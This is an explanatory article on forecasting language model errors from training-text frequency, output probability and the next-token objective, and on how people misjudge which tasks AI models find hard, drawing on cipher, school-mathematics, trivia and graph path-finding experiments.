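# Predicting language model errors from training data and the next-token objective

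## What does it mean to predict a language model's errors from its training?

Large language models often make mistakes that surprise their users. One line of research tries to predict those mistakes from the text developers trained the model on, the goal they trained it towards, and the way they split the text into units. A forecast based on such facts is a training-based prediction. The usual illustration compares two shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, a leading model of that year, to decode ordinary English sentences written in such ciphers, giving it the shift and an example. It decoded 76% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2.

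The web has many examples of a shift of 3 and few of a shift of 2, because Julius Caesar used a shift of 3 and writers who explain ciphers have followed him. Someone who knew this, and knew that GPT-4 had learned from text like that on the web, had reason to guess before running the model that it would do worse on the shift of 2. The ciphers themselves don't account for the gap, since a shift of 2 takes less counting and is, if anything, simpler.

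### Tokens, pretraining and the next-token objective

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, and developers finalize it before training starts. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I wrote a", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". To produce an answer, the system picks a token from this probability distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

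Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The model works through a very large body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability the next time. This goal is the next-token objective. Its usual measure is a loss, a number that training pushes down:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

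Here n is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given all the tokens before it. Some papers don't divide by n; *PretrainRL* (2026), for instance, writes the loss of a text as a sum.

Suppose a text begins with "I" and continues with the tokens "wrote", "a" and "letter", to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.1. Each token's term in the loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three terms are 4.61, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 2.76. If the last token had been "waffle", with a probability of 0.0001, its term would have been 9.21 and the loss 5.07. The loss therefore rises sharply when a model assigns almost no probability to a token that then occurs. Because every token in the training text adds one term, a pattern that occurs a million times counts a hundred thousand times as much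 as one that occurs ten times.

Many models then go through post-training, in which developers train them further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for correct answers. The stages vary between models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, whereas one version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Many models can also write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis because they conjectured that pretraining, which is much longer, does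 more to shape a model. They wrote that before reasoning models were common, and it remains a conjecture.

### The predictors and their rival

This form of argument comes from cognitive science and biology, where researchers explain what an animal or a mind does well by the problem it had to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and must find them again. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which are related birds that depend much less on buried seeds. McCoy and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models, with the training goal in place of survival and Internet text in place of the habitat. They caution that such explanations can mislead, as they sometimes have in biology, and they do not expect the training goal to account for everything a model does.

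The training objective alone gives a reason to expect some errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could avoid every false statement by answering "I don't know" to all questions, but it would then be useless as an estimate of what text is like, and pretraining rewards a good estimate. On this argument, a model that fits the distribution of text from limited data will make some errors, and a particular architecture can only add to them. The argument does not show where those errors will occur, so researchers use more specific quantities to predict that.

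Task frequency is how often the training text illustrates a kind of task, such as decoding a cipher with a shift of 3. Fact frequency is how often the text mentions a fact, or the people and things it links. *PretrainRL* calls the imbalance between common and rare facts a primary source of hallucination, the production of false statements as if they were true. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. For example, "30" is likelier than "29" because people write round numbers more often. Input probability is how likely the user's text is.

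These quantities can vary independently, so a careful experiment has to separate them. For example, a message in a rare cipher may decode to an ordinary sentence. In the comparison of shifts 2 and 3, the answers were all sentences from the same news service, so output probability cannot explain the difference.

The familiarity of a task variant is closely related to task frequency. A counterfactual variant is a familiar task with one of its usual assumptions changed, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. McCoy and colleagues treat models' poor performance on such variants as a special case of sensitivity to task frequency, though a researcher can construct a variant without counting anything in a corpus. The tokenizer is a different kind of predictor. A question about the letters of a word may be hard for a model that receives the word as a single token, however common the word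 is.

An alternative to all of these predictors is human difficulty, which is how hard a task is for people, usually measured as the share who get it wrong. Human projection is the assumption that what is hard for people will also be hard for an AI system. It is a reasonable starting point and will often agree with a training-based prediction, since much of what people find hard is also rare in text. Only cases where the two predictions differ can help decide between them, and the ciphers look like one. However, the ciphers' difficulty for people was inferred from their complexity rather than measured. McCoy and colleagues say that, without testing people in the same settings, they cannot make strong claims about how far models differ from humans. They suspect that people depend less on frequency, but they also cite evidence that people do better on a task they have practised than on a similar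 new one.

### Comparative claims and forecasts

"Predicting errors" can mean making a comparative claim, of the form "X is harder than Y for this model", or estimating the chance that the model will answer a particular question correctly. The literature is not always explicit about which is meant.

McCoy and colleagues explicitly make comparative claims, and do not hold that models are incapable of the harder tasks. The wording of the prompt hardly matters for their purpose if both conditions get the same treatment, and a better prompt that raises both scores to 100% would not refute them. They accept any setting that shows the expected difference as support, which makes the claim quite hard to refute. A comparative claim is also less useful to someone deciding whether to trust one answer, because "harder" is compatible with success rates of 99% and 98%.

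Three measures are common for judging how good a prediction is. In this invented example, a predictor estimated the model's chance of answering each of five questions correctly, and the model then answered them. The last column shows the same forecasts halved.

| Question | Forecast of success | Model's answer | Halved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.8 | right | 0.40 |
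| 3 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.3 | right | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.1 | wrong | 0.05 |

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. To compute it, one multiplies each forecast's difference from the average forecast by the matching result's difference from the average result, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. If right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the correlation in the example is 0.52. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values. McCoy and colleagues use it for a task in which models count the words in a list. Ignoring the sign, GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the correct number appears in text and 0.70 with the size of the number. Size is roughly what a person would use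 to predict accuracy, since longer lists take more work to count. Frequency was the better predictor for all five models except Llama 3. Small numbers are also more frequent, so the two predictors overlap considerably, and the difference between their correlations is more informative than either correlation alone.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. The example has three successes and two failures, which make six pairs. The predictor orders five of them correctly but ranks question 3 above question 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Papers that start from a model's uncertainty, such as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), equivalently define AUROC as the chance that a failure gets a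 higher uncertainty score than a success.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better. In this example it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01)/5 = 0.18. A baseline that always forecasts the overall success rate q scores q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for q = 0.6, so the example forecasts beat it. Halving the forecasts leaves the AUROC at 0.83 and the correlation at 0.52, because the order and relative spacing of the items are unchanged. But it raises the Brier score to 0.30, worse than the baseline, because it spoils the calibration, the match between stated chances and actual success rates. A low Brier score should also be judged against q, because for a model that is right 95% of the time, the baseline already scores 0.05.

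These measures can show how useful a comparative claim is for forecasting errors. Suppose a predictor uses only whether an item belongs to the common or the rare version of a task, and there are equally many items of each. GPT-4's accuracies of 76% and 2% on the two ciphers then imply an AUROC of 0.89. McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 translate English into variants of Pig Latin, a children's word game. It scored 42% on the most common variant and 23% on a rare one, which implies an AUROC of only 0.61. Even if the predictor forecasts exactly 0.42 and 0.23, its Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.22 for always forecasting the average accuracy. Both comparisons support the claim that rare tasks are harder, but only the cipher comparison would help much in identifying which answers are wrong.

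Researchers can compute a correlation or an AUROC directly from raw frequencies, such as counts of web pages. To compute a Brier score, they must first convert those counts into probabilities of success, which requires results from the model or a similar one.

Predicting errors on single items is also difficult with other methods. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained simple statistical predictors on the past results of 41 language models, with the text of each exam question as the only input. Most of the 492 pairings of model and predictor did little better than guessing, though a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Results were worse on a second set of questions that differed from those in training. These predictors use a model's past results but no information about its training data, so they are a benchmark for training-based prediction rather than an example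 of it. Their scores are also not directly comparable with the 0.89 above, because the cipher experiment compares a very common task with a very rare one, while the exam questions were not selected for such a contrast.

### Public text as a stand-in for secret data

Counting how often a task appears in a model's training text requires access to that text. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and even developers who publicly release a model's weights often keep the data private. Outsiders therefore count in public collections and assume that the proportions are similar. One popular collection is C4, a cleaned-up portion of the web pages gathered by the non-profit Common Crawl. It holds 156 billion tokens of English, according to Wollowski (2025), in *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides based on a standard textbook. Another is the Pile, which was assembled for training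 language models. Researchers also need a substitute for the model's own probabilities. McCoy and colleagues estimated the output probability of their sentences with GPT-2, an older model whose weights are public.

The assumption can fail. For example, C4's filters remove computer code, so C4 is a poor guide to how often programming tasks appear in a model's training data. In the cipher experiment, the most common shift in C4 was by far 13, which people in online forums use to hide spoilers, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of forums and expository pages. That may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and no outsider can check it. Some of the counts are also very small. The counts from the Pile were 68 for the most common Pig Latin variant and 8 for the rarest one that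 occurred at all, although the proportions in C4 were similar.

Models with published training data remove part of the problem. McCoy and colleagues tried an early one, OLMo, for their 2024 paper, but it scored 0% on most of the tasks, which left no pattern of errors to study. Later OLMo models are stronger. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family that includes a reasoning model. The developers released the data from every training stage, including post-training, so that researchers can trace a chain of thought back to the training text behind it.

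Frequency is hard to count even with complete training data. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) notes that any exact sequence longer than a few tokens occurs at most a handful of times in natural text. The relevant frequency is presumably how often the model has seen something similar, which requires a definition of similarity. The paper estimates this frequency from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, assuming that similar contexts have similar embeddings. In an artificial task with known frequencies, the estimates correlated with the true values. For the ciphers, researchers must similarly decide what counts as an illustration of the task: a page that names the shift, a page with a worked example, or any passage of enciphered text.

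## What do people expect a language model to get wrong, and how accurate are they?

Hardly any users of a language model could count how often a task appears in its training data, so they have to form their expectations another way. The obvious way is human projection, which is judging how hard a task is for the model by how hard it is for people. It misleads them when a task's difficulty differs between people and models.

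### Forecasts on school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured one such case with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school level. They collected an average of about 41 answers per problem from adults recruited online, and used the share of wrong answers as the problem's human difficulty. This share ranged from 0 to 92%, with a median of 24%. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the people.

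The model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly all adults solved. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in its results, and the regression slope was −0.001 (standard error 0.001). The regression presumably scores a right answer as 1 rather than 100, so the slope is about −0.1 in percentage points, which is still not distinguishable from zero.

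Next, 911 participants solved ten problems each and stated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small bonus for accurate forecasts. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Each group heard only about the kind of test-taker it was judging, AI or human.

On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, which was close to its actual score. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, when it got close to 80% at every level of difficulty. For every 10 more people in 100 who got a problem wrong, the forecast for ChatGPT was 3.2 points lower (a slope of −0.32). The forecasts correlated with ChatGPT's results, but much less than forecasts about people correlated with people's results.

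For beliefs about a person, the slope was −0.65, about twice as steep as for ChatGPT. Much of the difference seems to arise because people think machines are better at mathematics, which leaves less room for their forecasts to fall. Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of −0.35 among the most optimistic tenth of those forecasting a person, whose average forecasts were about as high as those for ChatGPT. The shallower slope for ChatGPT therefore may not mean that people project only half of human difficulty onto an AI system.

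An earlier experiment with trivia questions found the same high opinion of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 questions and estimate their own score and a partner's. The researchers matched the AI and human partners for accuracy, but participants who got no feedback rated an AI partner 3.0 points above themselves and a human partner only 0.8 points above. Participants who saw the true scores after every set still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. They also expected an AI partner's scores to vary less between topics such as art history and video games.

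### The ability model

People revise their expectations when they see a language model succeed or fail. Dreyfuss and Raux describe this revision with the ability model, which they adapt from the statistics of school testing. In the ability model, an agent has a single ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success p(θ, δ) rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The ability model also assumes that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard.

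Suppose a user thinks a new system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would solve 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a weak system would solve 75% and 10%. Bayes' rule gives the following results for these invented numbers.

| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Forecast for another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 17% | 17% |
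| Failure on a hard problem | 36% | 24% |
| Success on an easy problem | 56% | 32% |
| Success on a hard problem | 83% | 43% |

This is a sound way to judge people, and standard test statistics rely on it. With an AI system, however, users may misjudge the difficulty, δ. Dreyfuss and Raux model the difficulty a user perceives for an AI system as λδ(human) + (1 − λ)δ(AI), where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 1, the user judges difficulty entirely by human standards and takes an error on simple arithmetic as a sign that the system is weak in general. But ChatGPT missed easy and hard problems at much the same rate, so an error on an easy problem revealed no more about its ability than an error on a hard one.

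The experiment also tested this. Participants forecast how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and then forecast again. A success raised the forecast more when the problem they saw was harder for people, by 0.16 points for each point of difficulty. A failure lowered the forecast less when that problem was harder, by 0.08 points for each point of difficulty. The easy and hard problems that ChatGPT failed differed by about 68 points of difficulty, so failing an easy one lowered the forecast by roughly 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. Both effects are in the predicted direction, but the effect of failures is modest.

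A user who explains all performance by a single level of ability should also tend to adopt a system for all tasks or for none. If the system beats people on hard problems, this user will infer that it has more ability and should beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux set up a case where this inference is wrong. People solved 78% of the problems in an easy set and 23% in a hard set, while the AI solved 66% in each. Participants assigned 60 problems one by one to a person or the AI, saw each result, and then chose who should solve ten more problems from each set. The best choice was people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

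Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw it presented as a "black box", which the instructions described without human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both sets and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

These groups had only 59 and 58 members. An earlier sample of 309 people showed the same drop in over-adoption but no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of an increase to participants who misjudged which set was hard for people, and they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" the second time. Presenting the AI as a black box also lowered opinions of it generally, which could reduce adoption without any change in projection, although the difference remained after controlling for prior beliefs. The mistake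 also made only a small difference to the score here, since giving the AI everything would yield 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

A field experiment suggests that an odd mistake can put people off using a chatbot even when it is no worse than an ordinary one. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, matches questions to answers that staff have already approved, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. Asked about the best brand of car seat, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or recommend baby food. Parents rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much less likely to misunderstand the question in the second way. Among 905 parents, 39% of those who saw the stranger failures asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw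 the ordinary ones. They also used it less afterwards (1.3% compared with 3.3%), but that result is based on only about twenty people.

Not every experiment finds such an effect on behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw more errors used the AI tool less, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks had no significant effect on use. The difficulty of the failed tasks did affect how well participants expected the tool to perform. The ability model may therefore describe people's beliefs better than their behaviour.

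### From one answer to the next question

The ability model places all tasks in a domain on a single scale. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) did not assume this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked which of a model's answers change people's expectations about how it will do on which other questions. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's estimate of the chance that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its response to question x′.

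In one survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a model's response to another question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two collections for testing language models: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains tasks on which earlier models did poorly.

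With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and sampled more of those. The resulting 18,972 judgements contain many more changes than a random sample would.

People generalized in consistent ways. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether people's estimates would change with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would have little effect on expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted changes more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right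 ones (32%).

These generalizations can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose users realize the first model's limits and ask it only arithmetic questions, but assume the second is good at mathematics in general and ask it equal numbers of questions from all three fields. The first model will answer every question correctly, but the second will answer only two thirds correctly.

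To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers scored eight of them on how well their answers matched people's expectations. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let b be the person's estimate that the answer will be right. Each case then contributes

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

and the researchers average these values and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α stands for the cost of mistakes. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At the 50% threshold GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. At 99% the order was reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca.

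The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold (α = 99), the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so GPT-4's 0.379 means that the average estimated chance of a correct answer was about 62% for questions it missed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions per model and use BERT's predictions in place of people's actual estimates. It is safer to conclude that people were overconfident about all eight models, because none reached 0.4 at this threshold, while estimating 50% for every question would have scored 0.5 at any threshold.

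### Easy questions are easier but not safe

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found human difficulty a much more useful guide than the evidence so far suggests. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, they tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task: additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions from basic to graduate level, and practical transformations of text such as reordering a list. They chose a measure of difficulty for each task, such as the number of carries for additions, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the city was for questions about cities. They then used a survey to help convert these measures to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail. Unscrambling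 "efe" scores 18 on this scale, and unscrambling a jumble of 16 letters scores 97.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for almost every model and task, and the correlation was high in all cases except BLOOM models on addition. But the models also failed on some of the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest level of any task, after adjusting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It was reliable only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

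Difficulty can correlate strongly with a model's errors even when the model is unreliable on easy questions. If a model gets 60% of the easiest items right and its accuracy declines steadily to 10% on the hardest, difficulty perfectly predicts which levels have higher accuracy, but users can't rely on the model's answers at any level. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw versions but less concordant.

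Refusals didn't mark where the models became unreliable either. Earlier models often gave no usable answer, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer and seldom refused more as questions got harder. In a second survey, participants judged whether answers were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are simple to check.

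People use AI for easy tasks more often than they expect to, so its errors on those tasks matter. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants predicted that they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. Predicted and actual use differed significantly for eight of the twelve easy tasks and three of the twelve difficult ones.

### Why one study finds a correlation and another finds none

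The results on school mathematics seem to conflict with those in *Nature*. The choice of model can't be the main reason, because Zhou and colleagues included a version of GPT-3.5-turbo only a few months older than the ChatGPT 3.5 that Dreyfuss and Raux tested.

The range of tasks is a more likely explanation. Many of the items in the *Nature* study go beyond school level. If accuracy is flat across school mathematics and falls beyond it, both findings can be true. The two sets of items also vary in different ways. A longer sum requires more of the same work from a person or a model, so both are likely to do worse. School test problems differ in topic and wording, and what makes one hard for a 14-year-old may not make it hard for a model.

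The studies also define difficulty differently. Dreyfuss and Raux counted how many people failed each problem. For four of their five tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a feature of the item, scaled to match people's estimates of how many others would fail. They then computed correlations over 30 groups of items and averaged the results over 15 wordings of the prompt. Grouping and averaging remove much of the noise that weakens a correlation between single items, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux had only one ChatGPT answer per problem. But this can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because ChatGPT's accuracy was still flat when Dreyfuss and Raux grouped their problems into tenths by difficulty.

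Some of the features are also close to predictors based on training data. Little-known cities are hard for people and presumably rare in text, and long words tend to be rarer than short ones. A forecast based on how often facts appear in training text would predict much the same decline in the questions about cities. The *Nature* study gives good evidence that human difficulty can help predict errors, but it was not designed to show whether this is because models share people's difficulties or because rare things are hard for both.

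### Newer models and more experienced users

The forecasts of accuracy above concern models that are unnamed or date from 2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out models with sophisticated reasoning techniques. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a more recent experiment using GPT-4o, which is also no longer a leading model. The experiment tested how well people predict the model's choices, rather than whether its answers are right. Participants made a series of economic decisions, for instance about risk or sharing money, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice.

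In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice, so a cautious person expected a more cautious GPT-4o. He and colleagues call these tendencies anthropomorphic projection and self-projection, and find both in the same analysis. Participants were considerably better at predicting other people than at predicting GPT-4o. The researchers also show in a theoretical model that bringing an AI system's choices closer to human ones can leave some users worse off, because they then delegate more than they should. Vafa and colleagues make a similar argument about a more capable model.

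Participants who had used generative AI more were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, and He and colleagues found no evidence that they projected their own preferences substantially less. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which even highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 sometimes misjudged whether a task was within its abilities, and became less productive when they did.

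But neither frequent users nor consultants are experts on language models. Someone who knows how tokenizers work, or that the web has far more examples of one cipher than of another, could well make better forecasts than an ordinary user. There appears to be no published study in which such experts and laypeople predict the same answers from a current model, so we don't yet know how much that knowledge helps in practice.

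## Why would next-token training make errors depend on probability?

McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model that can use a shift cipher would decode ordinary sentences better than very odd ones, even though each message has exactly one correct decoding. They based this prediction on how developers train language models.

### A system shaped by one problem and used for another

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, after *telos*, Greek for "goal". They draw on the psychologist John Anderson's idea that a mind's goal, its environment, and the limits on what it can compute define the problem it has to solve. For a language model, these are next-token prediction, Internet text, and the limits of a neural network. Behavior that suits this problem may cause errors when people use the model for something else.

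Language models are trained to predict text, but a user who asks one to decode a cipher wants an exact calculation. Biologists have argued that a similar mismatch makes people prone to back pain, because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs and humans began to walk on two only recently. Since a language model is a statistical system trained on Internet text, McCoy and colleagues expect the statistics of that text to affect its answers even when those statistics are irrelevant to the task.

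### The Bayesian argument

To work out what the effect should be, they treat the model's task as finding the output with the highest probability given the input. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so the best candidate is the one with the highest P(input | output) × P(output). P(input | output) is the likelihood, which for a cipher is the chance that a given English sentence would produce this enciphered message. P(output) is the prior, or output probability.

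When a neural network decodes a cipher, a high prior can lead it to choose the wrong sentence. With exact likelihoods, the prior would not matter. The correct sentence would have a likelihood of 1 and every other sentence 0, and multiplying by 0 rules out a wrong sentence however common it is. But a network estimates these quantities from examples, and its estimates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. If a wrong sentence gets a small positive likelihood, a high prior can make it score higher than the correct one.

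The odds between two candidates show when this happens:

P(correct | input) / P(wrong | input) = [P(input | correct) / P(input | wrong)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)]

For example, GPT-4 once decoded a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons" as one about names that were "changed". With a shift of 13, these words become "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter, so a slight error about that letter is enough to make "changed" a plausible decoding. Suppose the model's estimates imply a likelihood of 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.05 for the wrong one, and the wrong one is 100 times more probable as text. The correct sentence's likelihood is 18 times higher, but its prior probability is 100 times lower, so the wrong sentence is about 5.6 times more probable overall.

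Suppose a better model has likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.0001. These favour the correct sentence by 9,990 to 1, which makes it about 100 times more probable than the wrong one despite its lower prior. The effect of output probability should therefore shrink as a model becomes more competent at a task. But it should return on harder items. If the wrong sentence had a prior a million times higher than the correct one, it would end up about 100 times more probable even in the better model. A longer or less familiar kind of message could also bring the effect back by making the likelihoods less decisive.

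A test on which a model gets nearly everything right therefore cannot show whether the effect of probability has gone, because the items may be too easy. At the other extreme, a model may be so bad at a task that all candidate answers have about the same likelihood, and the prior almost entirely determines its answer. McCoy and colleagues use this to explain why GPT-4 sometimes "decoded" messages in rare ciphers as famous quotations, including Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

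The argument also requires the model's estimates of what English text looks like (the prior) to be better than its estimates of how a cipher works (the likelihood). Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, because it holds for any set of probabilities. If both estimates were poor, the model's errors would not necessarily lean towards common sentences. The assumption is plausible, since almost every English passage in the training data helps with the prior, while only the few passages about ciphers help with the likelihood.

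### Three predictions of unequal strength

The derivation leads to the three predictors introduced earlier: task frequency, output probability and input probability. If the training text contains few examples of a task, the model's estimates of the likelihoods will be noisy, so accuracy should be lower on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity. Output probability should matter whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, which is most of the time.

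Input probability should matter because a model has also had less training on rare inputs. In text about ciphers, it is more likely to have seen the enciphered form of "time" than that of "emit", as McCoy and colleagues point out. But a network can often handle an input it has never seen if it has learned from similar ones. A model that has learned which letter stands for which can decode the enciphered form of "emit" even if that form never appeared in its training data. Input probability should have a large effect only when the answer depends on training on that specific input, as with a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from their name.

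McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to be the weakest of the three predictors because neural networks generalize to new inputs more easily than to new tasks. Generalization therefore helps less with rare tasks, such as a shift of 12, where the model must apply what it learned from a different task, a shift of 13. Their results mostly fit this ranking, and input probability had a large effect only when they asked models for people's birthdays.

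McCoy and colleagues make narrower claims than the phrase "embers of autoregression" may suggest. Autoregression means producing text one token at a time, with each token based on those before it. They would expect any system that models text to be sensitive to the probability of text, and any system that learns statistically to be sensitive to task frequency. They focus on next-token prediction because current language models use it, and leave it to others to test whether other objectives have the same effects. They also claim only that some tasks are harder than others. In their tests, larger models and better prompts raised accuracy without removing the pattern.

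### When the start of an answer depends on the end

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a failure that more training examples do not fix. More examples should help with rare tasks if those tasks are hard because the model has seen too few. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure they describe to teacher forcing, the standard procedure in which a model learns to predict each token of an answer given the correct tokens before it.

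Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. Each node has a number. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives the centre and the goal, which is the node at the end of one arm. The model must then write out the path between them. Suppose the centre is 7 and the connections are 18→52, 7→31, 31→4 and 7→18. If the goal is 52, the answer is 7, 18, 52. Working backwards makes the path easy to find, because only 18 leads to 52 and only 7 leads to 18.

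During training, however, a model can predict most of the path without working backwards. Given the correct tokens "7, 18", it can find 52 by looking for the connection that starts at 18, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. The shortcut fails only for the first node after the centre, because the centre has several connections.

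That first node is then the only token from which the model could learn to trace the path backwards, and it gives very little guidance. A procedure with one wrong step usually does no better than guessing, so training doesn't reward a nearly correct procedure more than a completely wrong one. For example, if each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 procedures to search, with no sign of whether the search was getting closer.

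The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs of a given shape, using both Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and Mamba, a different architecture. The models reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as choosing an arm at random would. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

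Writing the path in reverse, starting from the goal, removed the difficulty. Models trained this way did much better, and even those trained from scratch could solve the task. As a multi-token remedy, the researchers also replaced the correct answer tokens in the input with meaningless placeholders, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On most graphs, this was so hard that the models could not learn even the training examples. It worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as expected if they were working backwards.

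Later researchers largely accept the diagnosis. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimization under the next-token objective, and treats the task as a textbook example. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), the usual kind of language model can represent a solution, but it remained unclear whether teacher forcing could ever teach it one. The remedy does not always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted up to four tokens ahead failed on a graph with five arms of length five. Only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly.

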